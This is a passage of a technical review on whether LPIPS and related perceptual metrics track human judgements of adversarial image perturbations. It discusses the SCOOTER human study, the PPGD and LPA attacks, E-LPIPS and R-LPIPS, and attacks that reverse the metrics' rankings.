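Some researchers use an LPIPS value from earlier work as the point where changes become visible, instead of running a human study. *R-LPIPS*, for example, uses a threshold of 0.5, which it attributes to the 2021 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues.

The 2021 study found that average visibility rises with average LPIPS distance, but it didn't find a cutoff below which changes are invisible and above which people see them. It used 0.5 as the medium bound for the two LPIPS-bounded attacks, and at that bound people noticed one attack three times as often as the other.

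*R-LPIPS* also uses a different formula, squared and with learned weights, so a cutoff from the unweighted version with a square root doesn't carry over directly.

*R-LPIPS* searches for images with a large LPIPS distance from the original while keeping every colour value within 0.05 of its original on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all of these images exceed an LPIPS distance of 0.5. The paper calls a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, and so concludes that LPIPS is badly wrong about them.

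But 0.05 is about 12.75/255, more than one and a half times the L-infinity bound at which people noticed perturbations 39% of the time in the 2021 study and more than 80% of the time in the bird study. The noise pattern is different here, so those rates may not apply. LPIPS may well overstate how visible these changes are, but measuring by how much would require asking people whether they can see them.

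Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *RAID*, a dataset of 216,000 altered images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They measured the distance between each altered image and its original, and the table gives the averages and standard deviations. An SSIM of 1 means the two images are identical.

| L-infinity bound | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
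| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

All three LPIPS averages are below 0.5, so using that value as the cutoff would classify even the typical change at 32/255 as invisible, although people in both earlier studies often noticed noise at a quarter of that bound. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, about 73% of the images at 32/255 would fall below the cutoff.

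The standard deviations also show that a pixel bound controls LPIPS only loosely. At 8/255 the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean distance, and many images altered at 16/255 must have a larger distance than many altered at 32/255. An LPIPS threshold and a pixel threshold would therefore accept different images, and only human judgements could show which makes fewer mistakes.

Eddoubi and colleagues draw no conclusion about visibility from these numbers. They say a lower LPIPS value supports a claim of less measured distortion, but doesn't show that people can't see the change or that it falls below some visibility threshold. So they avoid calling their perturbations imperceptible, and describe those at 16/255 and 32/255 as worst-case changes with clearly measurable effects on the image's structure.

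## The 2025 SCOOTER study of recolouring and diffusion attacks

An LPIPS threshold accepts or rejects images one at a time, so testing it requires human judgements of individual images. In the SCOOTER study, Fazlija and colleagues had people rate images produced by six attacks that have no pixel bounds, then checked how well fifteen full-reference metrics, including LPIPS, predicted each image's rating.

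### How participants rated the images

Fazlija and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each attack, with 50 to 74 participants. They invited 599 people through Prolific, and 346 of them passed every check and finished the task.

Because many of these attacks change colours, participants first had to pass a colour-vision test by getting all five images right. They then read about what altered pictures can look like, with examples of filters, noise, greyscale and unusually sharp edges, and had to find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks. Three were badly corrupted photographs, which an attentive person would rate as modified, and three were pictures with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks.

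Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". The photographs appeared one at a time, and the software chose the two sets independently from a pool of thousands. On average, fewer than one photograph per participant appeared in both versions, so participants almost always rated an altered photograph without having seen the original.

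These participants were looking for alterations. The study's advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. They spent about six to eight seconds on each image.

### Three recolouring attacks and three diffusion attacks

All six attacks targeted the same ResNet-50, adversarially trained against L-infinity noise of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues wanted a robust classifier so that faint pixel noise would not fool it. They attacked 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly with high confidence, after checking them by hand for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. Participants saw only the altered images that fooled the classifier.

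SemAdv shifts a picture's hue and saturation without changing its brightness. cAdv uses a colourisation network, which adds colour to black-and-white photographs, and steers it towards colours that cause a mistake. NCF divides the picture into segments and gives each one realistic colours for that kind of object. In practice, NCF often tinted the whole picture strongly, while cAdv left distinct patches of colour.

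The other three attacks use diffusion models. DiffAttack alters the model's internal code for a picture while trying to preserve the picture's structure. It mostly changes edges in the background, but can also make textures unnaturally smooth or distort written text. AdvPP generates a picture that fools the classifier but has a similar meaning to the original, and tends to sharpen edges and deform the background. ACA makes an essentially new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

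### Testing for equivalence

Fazlija and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if people rate its images about as real as unaltered photographs. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it only measures evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. A small or noisy study may produce no such evidence even when the difference is large.

Suppose people rate the real photographs 0.5 points higher on average, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the interval also includes gaps of more than a full point, so the data don't show that the altered images look real.

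An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two averages differ by at least some margin. SCOOTER uses a margin of 0.2 points in either direction, which gives two hypotheses to reject:

$$\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}\le -0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}\ge 0.2$$

Here *μ* is a mean rating. If the data reject both hypotheses, the gap is smaller than 0.2 in either direction, with the usual 5% risk of error. A study with too little data fails this test instead of passing it by default. A gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 is statistically significant but passes easily, because it is well below 0.2 even after allowing for that error. The statistical model also accounts for different participants rating different images.

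The choice of 0.2 as the margin is open to question. Fazlija and colleagues simulated 50 million groups of 50 participants for each of the three recolouring experiments. In the experiment with the widest range, the groups' average ratings of real photographs ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, all within 0.2 of the overall average of 0.921. The margin therefore reflects how much an average can shift with the choice of participants, not how large a gap would matter to a viewer. This would be a serious problem for an attack close to the margin, but none was.

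### Mean ratings and the size of the gap

| Attack | Images that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

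All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failure alone doesn't prove that people can tell the images apart, since too little data can also cause it. But for every attack, the test of whether the gap was below the 0.2 margin gave a p-value of 1.000, so testing whether it was above the margin would give one minus that value, or less than 0.001. This is very strong evidence that the gaps exceeded the margin, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin.

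A seventh experiment, with 50 more participants, tested an attack called GA-DMI-FSA. It develops its images on a set of other networks, with the aim of fooling the target as well. Participants rated its images −0.518 on average and the real photographs 0.487, a gap of 1.01. The attack also failed the test, and only 3.6% of its images fooled the classifier.

Across the seven attacks, those that succeeded more often were generally easier to spot, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.82 between success rate and rating gap. This suggests a trade-off between success and imperceptibility, although Fazlija and colleagues conclude that the two do not correlate. Image selection may explain part of the correlation, because an attack that succeeds on few photographs probably succeeds on the easiest ones, which may need smaller changes.

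The ratings of real photographs also changed with the attack. They averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the six main experiments but only 0.587 alongside AdvPP images, presumably because subtler alterations made people suspicious of all the images. An image's rating therefore depends partly on the other images in the experiment, which makes some comparisons ambiguous. For example, SemAdv images got a higher average rating than ACA images, but ACA had the smaller gap between real and altered images.

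### Fifteen metrics and the ratings of individual images

Fazlija and colleagues averaged the ratings of each altered image and compared the average with the image's score on each of fifteen metrics. They calculated Spearman's correlation separately for each attack, with the signs set so that a positive value means people rated images as more real when the metric scored them as closer to their originals. The table gives the best and worst metric for each attack. The ratings per image are the total number of ratings divided by the number of images.

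| Attack | Altered images | Ratings per image | Best metric | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 422 | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | 893 | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 |
| NCF | 1,839 | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| ACA | 1,099 | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

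LPIPS was neither the best nor the worst metric for any attack, so its correlation lies between the two values in each row. It can't exceed 0.459 for SemAdv or 0.097 for AdvPP. Even TOPIQ, a more recent metric based on neural-network features, was the best for only four attacks and had a slightly negative correlation for cAdv.

The best metric for NCF was PSNR, a rescaled version of the average squared difference between pixels. LPIPS therefore did no better on NCF than a measure closely related to L2 distance. Every correlation was below 0.15, so this is weak evidence about which metric is better, but LPIPS's advantage over L2 in the studies by Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't extend to this test.

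Fazlija and colleagues conclude that no existing full-reference metric can reliably replace human judgements of imperceptibility. Their data support this for people who rate an image without seeing its original. Whether LPIPS also fails to measure how visible a change is depends on why the correlations are so low.

### The participants did not see the originals

The participants judged only whether a picture looked like an untouched photograph, so a convincing recolouring could get a high rating despite a large LPIPS distance.

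The original photograph also affects the rating. Some of the real photographs had poor resolution or a yellow cast from indoor lighting, and the instructions warned participants about this. A photograph that looks suspicious before the attack will probably still look suspicious afterwards, however small the change, and a metric that measures only the change cannot predict that part of the rating.

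Researchers could reduce this problem by subtracting the original's average rating from the altered image's. Across the six experiments, participants gave 17,300 ratings to the 2,966 originals, about six per image, and Fazlija and colleagues have released the data. A metric that tracks the damage an attack does should correlate better with the difference than with the raw rating. The difference still wouldn't measure how often people notice a change when they can see both images.

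### Few ratings and narrow ranges

The small number of ratings per image also lowers the correlations, by an amount that depends on how far people agree. If *k* people rate each image and *c* is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same image, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

where *r*_true is the correlation the metric would have with an average over a very large number of raters. Suppose *c* is 0.2. The square root is then about 0.54 for NCF, so PSNR's observed 0.149 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.28. That is a substantial correction, although the result is still weak.

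This can't explain the result for AdvPP, which had about ten ratings per image. With the same value of *c*, TOPIQ's correlation of 0.097 would rise only to about 0.11. For the true correlation to be 0.5, *c* would have to be about 0.004, which would mean people hardly agreed about which AdvPP images looked real.

The correlation of 0.097 may be due to chance. With 241 images, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.065, so if fifteen independent metrics had no relation to the ratings, the best of them would typically reach about 0.11. The fifteen metrics here are not independent, which would lower that figure somewhat, but there is little sign that any of them predicted the AdvPP ratings.

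Each correlation also covers a single attack at a single setting, which leaves less variation to predict. People gave nearly every NCF and cAdv image a low rating. An average near −1.7 is possible only if more than two-thirds of the individual ratings were −2, the bottom of the scale. A metric can do little to rank images that almost everyone considers definitely modified.

A narrow range in the metric's own scores may also have lowered the correlations. TOPIQ agreed best with people on SemAdv and DiffAttack, where its scores had standard deviations of 0.104 and 0.056. For the other four attacks, the standard deviation was between 0.025 and 0.046. This pattern fits the explanation, though LPIPS scores may be spread differently.

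SemAdv and AdvPP are useful to compare because both have many ratings per image and average ratings well above the bottom of the scale. People's ratings followed TOPIQ moderately well for SemAdv and hardly at all for AdvPP. The type of change may matter, as well as the difference in range. A larger shift in hue usually makes a whole picture look less natural, so distance from the original is informative. With AdvPP, a small deformation in the wrong place could make it obvious that a picture was altered, while a larger one in a blurry background might look fine.

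### Why this doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.94

Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS across conditions, whereas the SCOOTER correlations are across individual images within one attack. These results can both be true, as in the invented example with noise, warping and recolouring. In the 2021 study, participants also saw both versions of each photograph, and none of the attacks used a diffusion model.

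The closer comparison would be between each attack's average LPIPS distance and its average rating. Fazlija and colleagues report such averages for TOPIQ. Across the six attacks, their Pearson correlation with the average ratings of altered images is only about 0.26. The largest mismatch is for ACA, whose images are the furthest from the originals by TOPIQ but were rated the third most real. This is unsurprising, because ACA replaces the whole picture and people rated the result without comparing it with the original, as TOPIQ does.

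Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a multimodal AI model from OpenAI, the same rating scale and one image at a time, also without the original. Its average ratings for the six attacks correlate with people's at about 0.94. This suggests that the mismatch between tasks is an important reason for TOPIQ's poor result, although six points are very few and AdvPP strongly influences the correlation, which is about 0.82 without it.

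Even so, GPT-4o gave AdvPP images an average of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. It recognised only 29% of them as altered. As with the LPIPS results of Nanda and colleagues, the averages correlated at well above 0.9, but the scores for a particular case were badly wrong.

Some of the study's other automated metrics compare whole collections of images, and they ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. One of these, the Fréchet distance, compares the statistics of the altered images with those of the real photographs. NCF, the attack that people found easiest to spot, scored best on it. But this distance tends to be larger for smaller collections, and NCF produced about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP produced 241, so the reversal may come partly from the number of images. LPIPS compares one pair of images at a time and doesn't have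 this problem, so the result is not evidence against LPIPS.

The low per-image correlations matter more for how people use LPIPS. An attacker who makes many versions of a recoloured picture and keeps those with the smallest LPIPS distance shouldn't expect them to look much more natural to someone who has never seen the original. Evaluating a defence that bounds each image's LPIPS distance requires knowing whether people can see the change when they compare the original and altered images, which SCOOTER did not test.

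### An earlier study found cAdv images almost indistinguishable

People rated cAdv images at −1.674 in SCOOTER, but the attack looked far more convincing in its original evaluation. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) showed Mechanical Turk workers an altered and an unaltered picture and asked which was realistic. Workers chose the cAdv picture 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. SCOOTER's settings seem to match a slightly different version of cAdv, which workers chose 47.3% of the time.

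The averages and standard deviations of the SCOOTER ratings imply a very different figure. A randomly chosen cAdv rating would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a real photograph only around 5% of the time.

Much of this difference probably comes from the task. Bhattad and colleagues used 200 altered images and their originals but formed 600 different pairs for each attack, so many pairs must have shown two different scenes. The results fit this, since workers chose the cAdv picture 65% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 30% of the time when it showed a photocopier. They had similar preferences when the alteration was only faint noise. A dislike of photocopiers could not have affected the choice if both pictures had shown the same one. Choosing by subject pulls the overall score towards 50%, however visible the alteration is.

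A test with much stronger noise shows how large this effect may be. The largest change to any colour value averaged 0.347, which is about 88/255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, or eleven times the common bound of 8/255. Workers still chose the noisy picture as the realistic one 33.2% of the time. If that noise was always visible, scores in this study effectively ran from about 33% to 50%, and the cAdv score of 47.3% is about a sixth of the way down that range. A score near 50% therefore doesn't mean that nobody could spot the recolouring, although the cAdv images looked much better than the heavily noisy ones.

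Another difference is that the Mechanical Turk workers saw each pair for three seconds, whereas SCOOTER's participants had unlimited time, had passed a colour-vision test and had just seen examples of unnatural colours. These conditions should make recolouring easier for them to spot.

The images also differed because the attacks were run against different classifiers. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and fooled it on nearly every image. Against SCOOTER's robust ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on only 30.8% of images, and Fazlija and colleagues note that the colours looked more extreme than in the original paper's examples. They suggest that the robust classifier required stronger changes or that the original paper chose flattering examples. The 2019 attack, however, had to produce a particular wrong label, which is normally harder than producing any wrong label and may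 require larger changes.

SCOOTER also ranked the attacks differently. Bhattad and colleagues dismissed SemAdv images as unrealistic and easy for people to recognise, but SCOOTER's participants rated them considerably more real than cAdv images. SemAdv fooled the robust classifier less than half as often as cAdv, so its successes may have come from photographs that needed only a mild colour shift.

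Fazlija and colleagues argue that their findings don't depend on the robust classifier. They ran their altered images through four ordinary classifiers and found almost no relation between an image's rating and the number of classifiers it fooled, with Spearman correlations from −0.159 to 0.076. This doesn't settle the matter, because all the images had been made to fool the robust network, and an attack on an ordinary network could stop at a much smaller change. To separate the effect of the classifier from that of the task, researchers would need to run cAdv against the robust network and an ordinary one on the same photographs and have the same people rate the results.

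## Attacks optimised against LPIPS

A metric can match human judgements closely on existing attacks and still fail when an attacker optimises against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a metric's errors on randomly altered images have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If an attacker tried a million independent alterations and kept the most misleading one, the error would typically be about 24 points. An attacker who uses the metric's gradient, which gives each pixel's effect on the distance, doesn't have to search at random and may find much larger errors.

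LPIPS can assign a small distance to a change that people easily see. This helps an attacker who has to stay within an LPIPS bound, because some obvious alterations then fall within it. LPIPS can also assign a large distance to a change that people can't see. The bound then excludes some alterations that nobody would notice, and a defence tested only within the bound may turn out to be weak against them.

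### How PPGD and LPA search within a bound

The two LPIPS-bounded attacks in the 2021 study, PPGD and LPA, are useful here because people judged their images.

PPGD works in small steps. Under an L2 bound, the best small step simply follows the gradient of the classifier's error. Under an LPIPS bound it's harder to find, because two patterns with the same amount of pixel change can have very different LPIPS distances. PPGD treats both the error and the activations as linear near the current image. If *g* is the gradient of the error and *J* is the matrix of how strongly each activation responds to each pixel, the best step is

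$$\delta^*\propto (J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

The inverse enlarges the parts of the gradient that barely affect the LPIPS distance. PPGD therefore favours changes that affect the classifier a lot and LPIPS very little, some of which people may be able to see. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, the matrix to invert has more than 22 billion entries, so PPGD approximates the result with five iterations of a standard method.

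When a step goes past the bound, PPGD projects the image back. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two projection methods. One blends the altered image with the original until the distance is small enough, and the other uses Newton's method to look for a nearby image inside the bound. In one test with a bound of 0.5, a PAT-trained classifier had 45.2% accuracy against PPGD with blending and 28.7% with Newton's method. The paper's appendix describes each method as the one used throughout, so it's unclear which produced the images in the human study.

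LPA replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound *ε* and proportional to the excess outside it. The weight *λ* starts at 0.01, and LPA multiplies it by ten after any round that ends outside the bound. After five rounds, LPA projects the image back to the bound if it is still outside. The search can pass through images outside the bound before reaching one inside, which may be why LPA fools classifiers more often than PPGD.

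### Equal LPIPS bounds, unequal visibility

Both attacks measured LPIPS with AlexNet, and both targeted classifiers trained with PAT.

| LPIPS bound | People noticed PPGD | People noticed LPA | PPGD success | LPA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% | 47.9% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% | 68.6% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 91.8% | 100% |

People noticed PPGD 25% of the time at a bound of 1. For LPA, linear interpolation between the two nearest measurements gives the same rate at a bound of about 0.46. PPGD's bound is more than twice LPA's, a difference too large for random variation in the answers to explain.

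LPIPS could still match human judgements of both attacks if the distances of PPGD's images were well below the bound of 0.5. If visibility rises linearly from the false-alarm rate of 4.1% at zero distance to LPA's 14% at 0.25, PPGD's 9% corresponds to an average distance of about 0.12. But PPGD failed on 31% of the images, where it probably used the whole bound. Those images would bring the average to about 0.16 even if PPGD had left all the others unchanged. If visibility rose more slowly at first, the required average would be about 0.18, but the images on which PPGD succeeded would still have to be almost unchanged.

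Early stopping therefore probably explains only part of the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues have released the images and the answers, so anyone can check this by measuring the distances.

The difference in visibility also affects how the attacks compare in strength. The paper calls LPA "by far the strongest adversarial attack at a given level of perceptibility", and at an LPIPS bound of 0.5 it beats PPGD by 30 percentage points. But when people notice each attack 25% of the time, the estimated success rates are 95% for LPA and 92% for PPGD. At a detection rate of 14%, both are about 76%. Almost all of LPA's advantage over PPGD at a fixed LPIPS bound therefore comes with more visible changes. Both attacks still look much stronger than L2 noise, which has an estimated success rate of 69% when people notice it 25% of the time.

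These results don't show that optimisation makes LPIPS useless. PPGD and LPA supplied six of the 21 conditions behind the correlation of 0.94, which would have been lower if their images had departed sharply from the overall pattern. But this was a fairly weak test, because both attacks are designed to increase the classifier's error and use LPIPS only as a limit, so their objective doesn't reward more visible changes. A harder test would search directly for images on which LPIPS and human judgements disagree.

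### Searching for LPIPS's errors directly

Kettunen and colleagues, in *E-LPIPS*, ran this kind of search in both directions on 30 photographs.

To find visible changes with a small LPIPS distance, they took a photograph *a* and an unrelated target photograph *b*. They then looked for the image closest to *b* that LPIPS still placed near *a*:

$$\min_x\|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\epsilon$$

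They set *ε* to the LPIPS distance between *a* and a slightly noisy copy of *a*. The search produced images that looked wildly different from *a*. If LPIPS matched human vision, those images would have looked about as close to *a* as the noisy copy did.

To produce the opposite error, they maximised the LPIPS distance from *a* while keeping the L2 distance small. The table gives the average results for LPIPS with two backbones and for E-LPIPS, the more robust version they propose. The first column of numbers is in multiples of the L2 distance between a photograph and its noisy copy. The second is in multiples of the metric's average distance between different photographs in the dataset.

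| Metric | L2 distance reached while the metric stays small | Metric distance reached while L2 stays small |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG | 16.2 | 3.12 |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet | 15.2 | 1.74 |
| E-LPIPS | 3.0 | 0.63 |

With VGG, the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly altered copy was three times the typical distance between two different photographs. No plausible visibility threshold could allow for that error, because if the threshold were high enough for the altered copy to count as unchanged, most pairs of different photographs would also count as identical.

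These numbers use L2 distance to estimate visibility, despite its known failures, so 16 times the L2 distance doesn't mean 16 times the visibility. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the just-noticeable changes to the macaw photograph differed about fourfold in L2 distance. The gap here is much larger, and the printed examples plainly differ from their originals. The weakness of L2 matters more when the distance is small, because a change that is small in L2 can still be visible if it forms a pattern or falls on a smooth area.

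Showing the images to people would remove the need for a metric to stand in for human judgement. In 2008, Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed a way to do this called maximum differentiation competition, which Laidlaw and colleagues cite as related to their own attacks. Researchers hold one metric constant while making another as high or as low as possible, then ask people to compare the resulting images. If people can easily tell apart two images that a metric scores as equally close to the original, the metric fails to capture a visible difference.

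### Why LPIPS has such large errors

Kettunen and colleagues also measured how strongly LPIPS responds to different patterns of small change. For a small change *v* to an image, the distance is approximately

$$d(x,x+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^\top Hv$$

where the matrix *H* describes the curvature of the distance around the image. Its largest eigenvalue gives the response to the pattern that raises LPIPS most, and its smallest gives the response to the pattern that raises it least. For LPIPS, the largest was on average about 112 million times the smallest, compared with about 26,000 times for a simplified E-LPIPS.

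Near the original image, the LPIPS distance grows with the square of the change. A change along the pattern LPIPS is least sensitive to can be about 10,000 times as large in L2 terms as one along the pattern it is most sensitive to and have the same LPIPS distance. For the simplified E-LPIPS, the factor is about 160. An attacker can therefore make large changes that LPIPS underrates by using patterns it barely responds to. Small changes along the sensitive patterns can also produce large distances.

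Human vision is also more sensitive to some patterns than to others, so uneven sensitivity isn't in itself a fault in a metric. L2, which treats all patterns alike, performs worse on ordinary images. Uneven sensitivity becomes a problem where the metric's sensitivities differ from ours. The eigenvalues describe only the metric, so they can't show how often this happens, but with such a wide range it could happen often.

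### Reversing LPIPS's choice between two images

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, studied small changes to which LPIPS assigns too large a distance. They used the original validation data from Zhang and colleagues, in which people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to a reference. From more than 36,000 of these comparisons, they kept the 12,227 on which everyone agreed. They then altered the patch that the metric had rated as closer until the other patch was rated closer.

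The study used three attacks. FGSM and PGD add noise, limited here to about 6.4/255 and 3.8/255 respectively, and the one-pixel attack changes a single pixel. The table gives the share of comparisons that each metric initially got right, then the share of those correct judgements that each attack reversed. DISTS is another metric based on neural-network features, designed to tolerate differences in texture and small shifts.

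| Metric | Right before the attack | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS and DISTS agree with people about equally well when there is no attack. Under a PGD attack, however, LPIPS with AlexNet gave the human answer both before and after the attack in only about 20% of the comparisons, while DISTS did so in 72% and L2 in 61%. Agreement with people on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how a metric behaves under attack. The PGD attack took at most about 30 small steps, so a longer one might have reversed more of the metrics' choices.

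Ghildyal and Liu checked that the changes were imperceptible by looking at the images and calculating the root mean square error (RMSE), which is L2 distance expressed as a typical change per colour value. The successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet had an average RMSE of 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. Ghildyal and Liu also applied StAdv, the warping attack, which reversed 4,658 of the 11,303 choices that LPIPS with AlexNet had got right. They discarded the warped patches with an RMSE above 3 and then others that looked doubtful, leaving 2,726.

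RMSE has the same weaknesses as L2, and researchers who know what to look for may judge differently from other people. Participants in the 2021 study noticed L-infinity noise at 4/255 only 11% of the time. This supports the claim for PGD, but they saw full-size photographs with noise aimed at a classifier. The claim is less secure for the one-pixel attack. Ghildyal and Liu describe one such change, with an RMSE of 1.38, as hardly visible. If the RMSE was calculated over all the colour values of a 64×64-pixel patch, the altered pixel changed by about 88 out of 255 in each colour channel, which could look like a speck on a smooth background.

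The one-pixel result is still strong evidence that LPIPS overrates some tiny changes, even if people can see a few of them. In these comparisons, everyone had agreed on which patch was closer to the original. A faint speck on that patch would rarely change their minds, but it reversed the LPIPS ranking.

This kind of overrating also matters outside classifier research. Ghildyal and Liu give the example of someone who slightly alters a copyrighted picture before uploading it so that a program searching for copies will miss it.

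### Making LPIPS harder to attack

The robust version proposed by Kettunen and colleagues, E-LPIPS, compares many randomly transformed copies of the two images and averages the results:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_T\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\big]$$

Each transformation *T* applies to both images and may shift them by a few pixels, flip them, swap their colour channels, darken them or shrink them. To mislead E-LPIPS, an attacker needs a single alteration that misleads LPIPS under most of these transformations. E-LPIPS also compares more layers, randomly switches off 1% of the network's activations, and averages the responses in each small region instead of keeping only the strongest (max pooling).

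Random transformations like those in E-LPIPS have failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is different because an attacker has to control activations throughout the network, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing its final output. Their attacks on E-LPIPS took the random transformations into account, so the attacker's ignorance of them can't explain why E-LPIPS did well.

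E-LPIPS has an advantage in their tests because its additional layers include the input image itself. The metric therefore contains a weighted L2 distance, and they also used L2 to judge the attacks. This probably explains little of the improvement, because the extra layers and average pooling together reduced the L2 distance that the attack could reach only from 16.3 to 14.5 times that of the noisy copy. Shifts, flips and swaps reduced it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, rescaling to 4.6 and switching off activations to 3.0.

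E-LPIPS scored 69.2% on Zhang's human judgements, between LPIPS with VGG (68.7%) and LPIPS with SqueezeNet (70.1%). Its added robustness therefore came with almost no loss of agreement with people on ordinary distortions.

E-LPIPS did less well on the 2,726 warped patches that Ghildyal and Liu made to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet. The warps reversed 21% of the choices that E-LPIPS had got right, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG, the backbone that E-LPIPS uses. After 20 steps of added PGD noise, E-LPIPS did better than LPIPS with VGG, with 33% of its correct choices reversed compared with 43%.

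Ghazanfari and colleagues, in *R-LPIPS*, instead applied adversarial training to the metric. They fitted the channel weights to Zhang's human judgements as usual, but perturbed one of the two distorted patches to maximise the prediction error. The AlexNet backbone stayed the same, so R-LPIPS differs from LPIPS only in its channel weights.

The R-LPIPS paper tested LPIPS and its adversarially trained version, R-LPIPS, on Zhang's human judgements, with and without L-infinity noise of up to 8/255 optimised against the metric. Averaged over the six test sets, noise on one patch lowered the score of LPIPS from 69.8% to 59.9%, and that of R-LPIPS from 69.2% to 62.4%. Adversarial training therefore reduced the loss from about ten points to about seven.

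Another of their tests seems to show a much larger improvement, but a change of scale could explain it. Noise that pushed nearly every LPIPS distance above 0.5 left R-LPIPS distances far below that value, as did noise aimed at R-LPIPS itself. However, training can change the overall scale of the weights, and halving every weight would divide every distance by four without changing which of two patches is closer. Low R-LPIPS distances are evidence of robustness only if R-LPIPS still gives much larger distances for obvious changes. Kettunen and colleagues avoided this problem by expressing distances relative to those between different photographs.

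The same uncertainty applies to attacks bounded by R-LPIPS. Against one PAT-trained classifier, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in PPGD reduced accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3%, but both versions used a bound of 0.5, which may allow larger changes under R-LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the resulting perturbations as invisible to human eyes but didn't test this on people.

Reducing sensitivity to noise can also make underrating worse. A metric that always returned zero would never overrate a change, but it would underrate every visible one. Kettunen and colleagues' search for unrelated-looking images tests for underrating, but the search for noise that raises R-LPIPS tests only for overrating.

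None of the human judgements used to score E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS were of adversarial perturbations. The closest evidence from people is the June 2020 experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which adversarially trained backbones matched human judgements of adversarial images less closely than ordinary backbones did. R-LPIPS keeps an ordinary backbone and retrains only the weights, so it may not have this weakness. Running R-LPIPS on the images released from the 2021 study would test this directly, at least for that study's seven attacks.

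### Reporting several metrics together

Some researchers respond to these weaknesses by reporting several metrics. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report nine in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, because metrics can disagree about adversarial images and attackers can optimise against any single metric. Six of the nine, including LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ, compare the altered image with its original. Two rate the altered image alone, and one compares whole collections of images.

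Comparing metrics helps most when they are built differently. In Ghildyal and Liu's transfer test, warps and noise designed to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet reversed 43% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with VGG and 33% of those made by DISTS, but only 12% of those made by L2. Three metrics based on neural networks may therefore share an error. Disagreement between LPIPS and L2 is a useful warning, although it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

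Researchers usually compare attacks at the same pixel bound, where attacks that fool more classifiers tend to leave more visible traces. Dai and colleagues instead vary the bound from 2/255 to 32/255 and compare image quality at equal success rates. One common attack needed a bound of 22/255 to reach about 50% success, while a stronger one needed only 6/255. At equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost all the quality metrics.

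One proposed method discourages an attack from changing many pixels by the maximum amount allowed. At a bound of 16/255, it lowered the LPIPS distance of one attack by 31%, and the other reported metrics improved too. This is better evidence of reduced visibility than an improvement in LPIPS alone, but it doesn't mean that people would notice the changes 31% less often.

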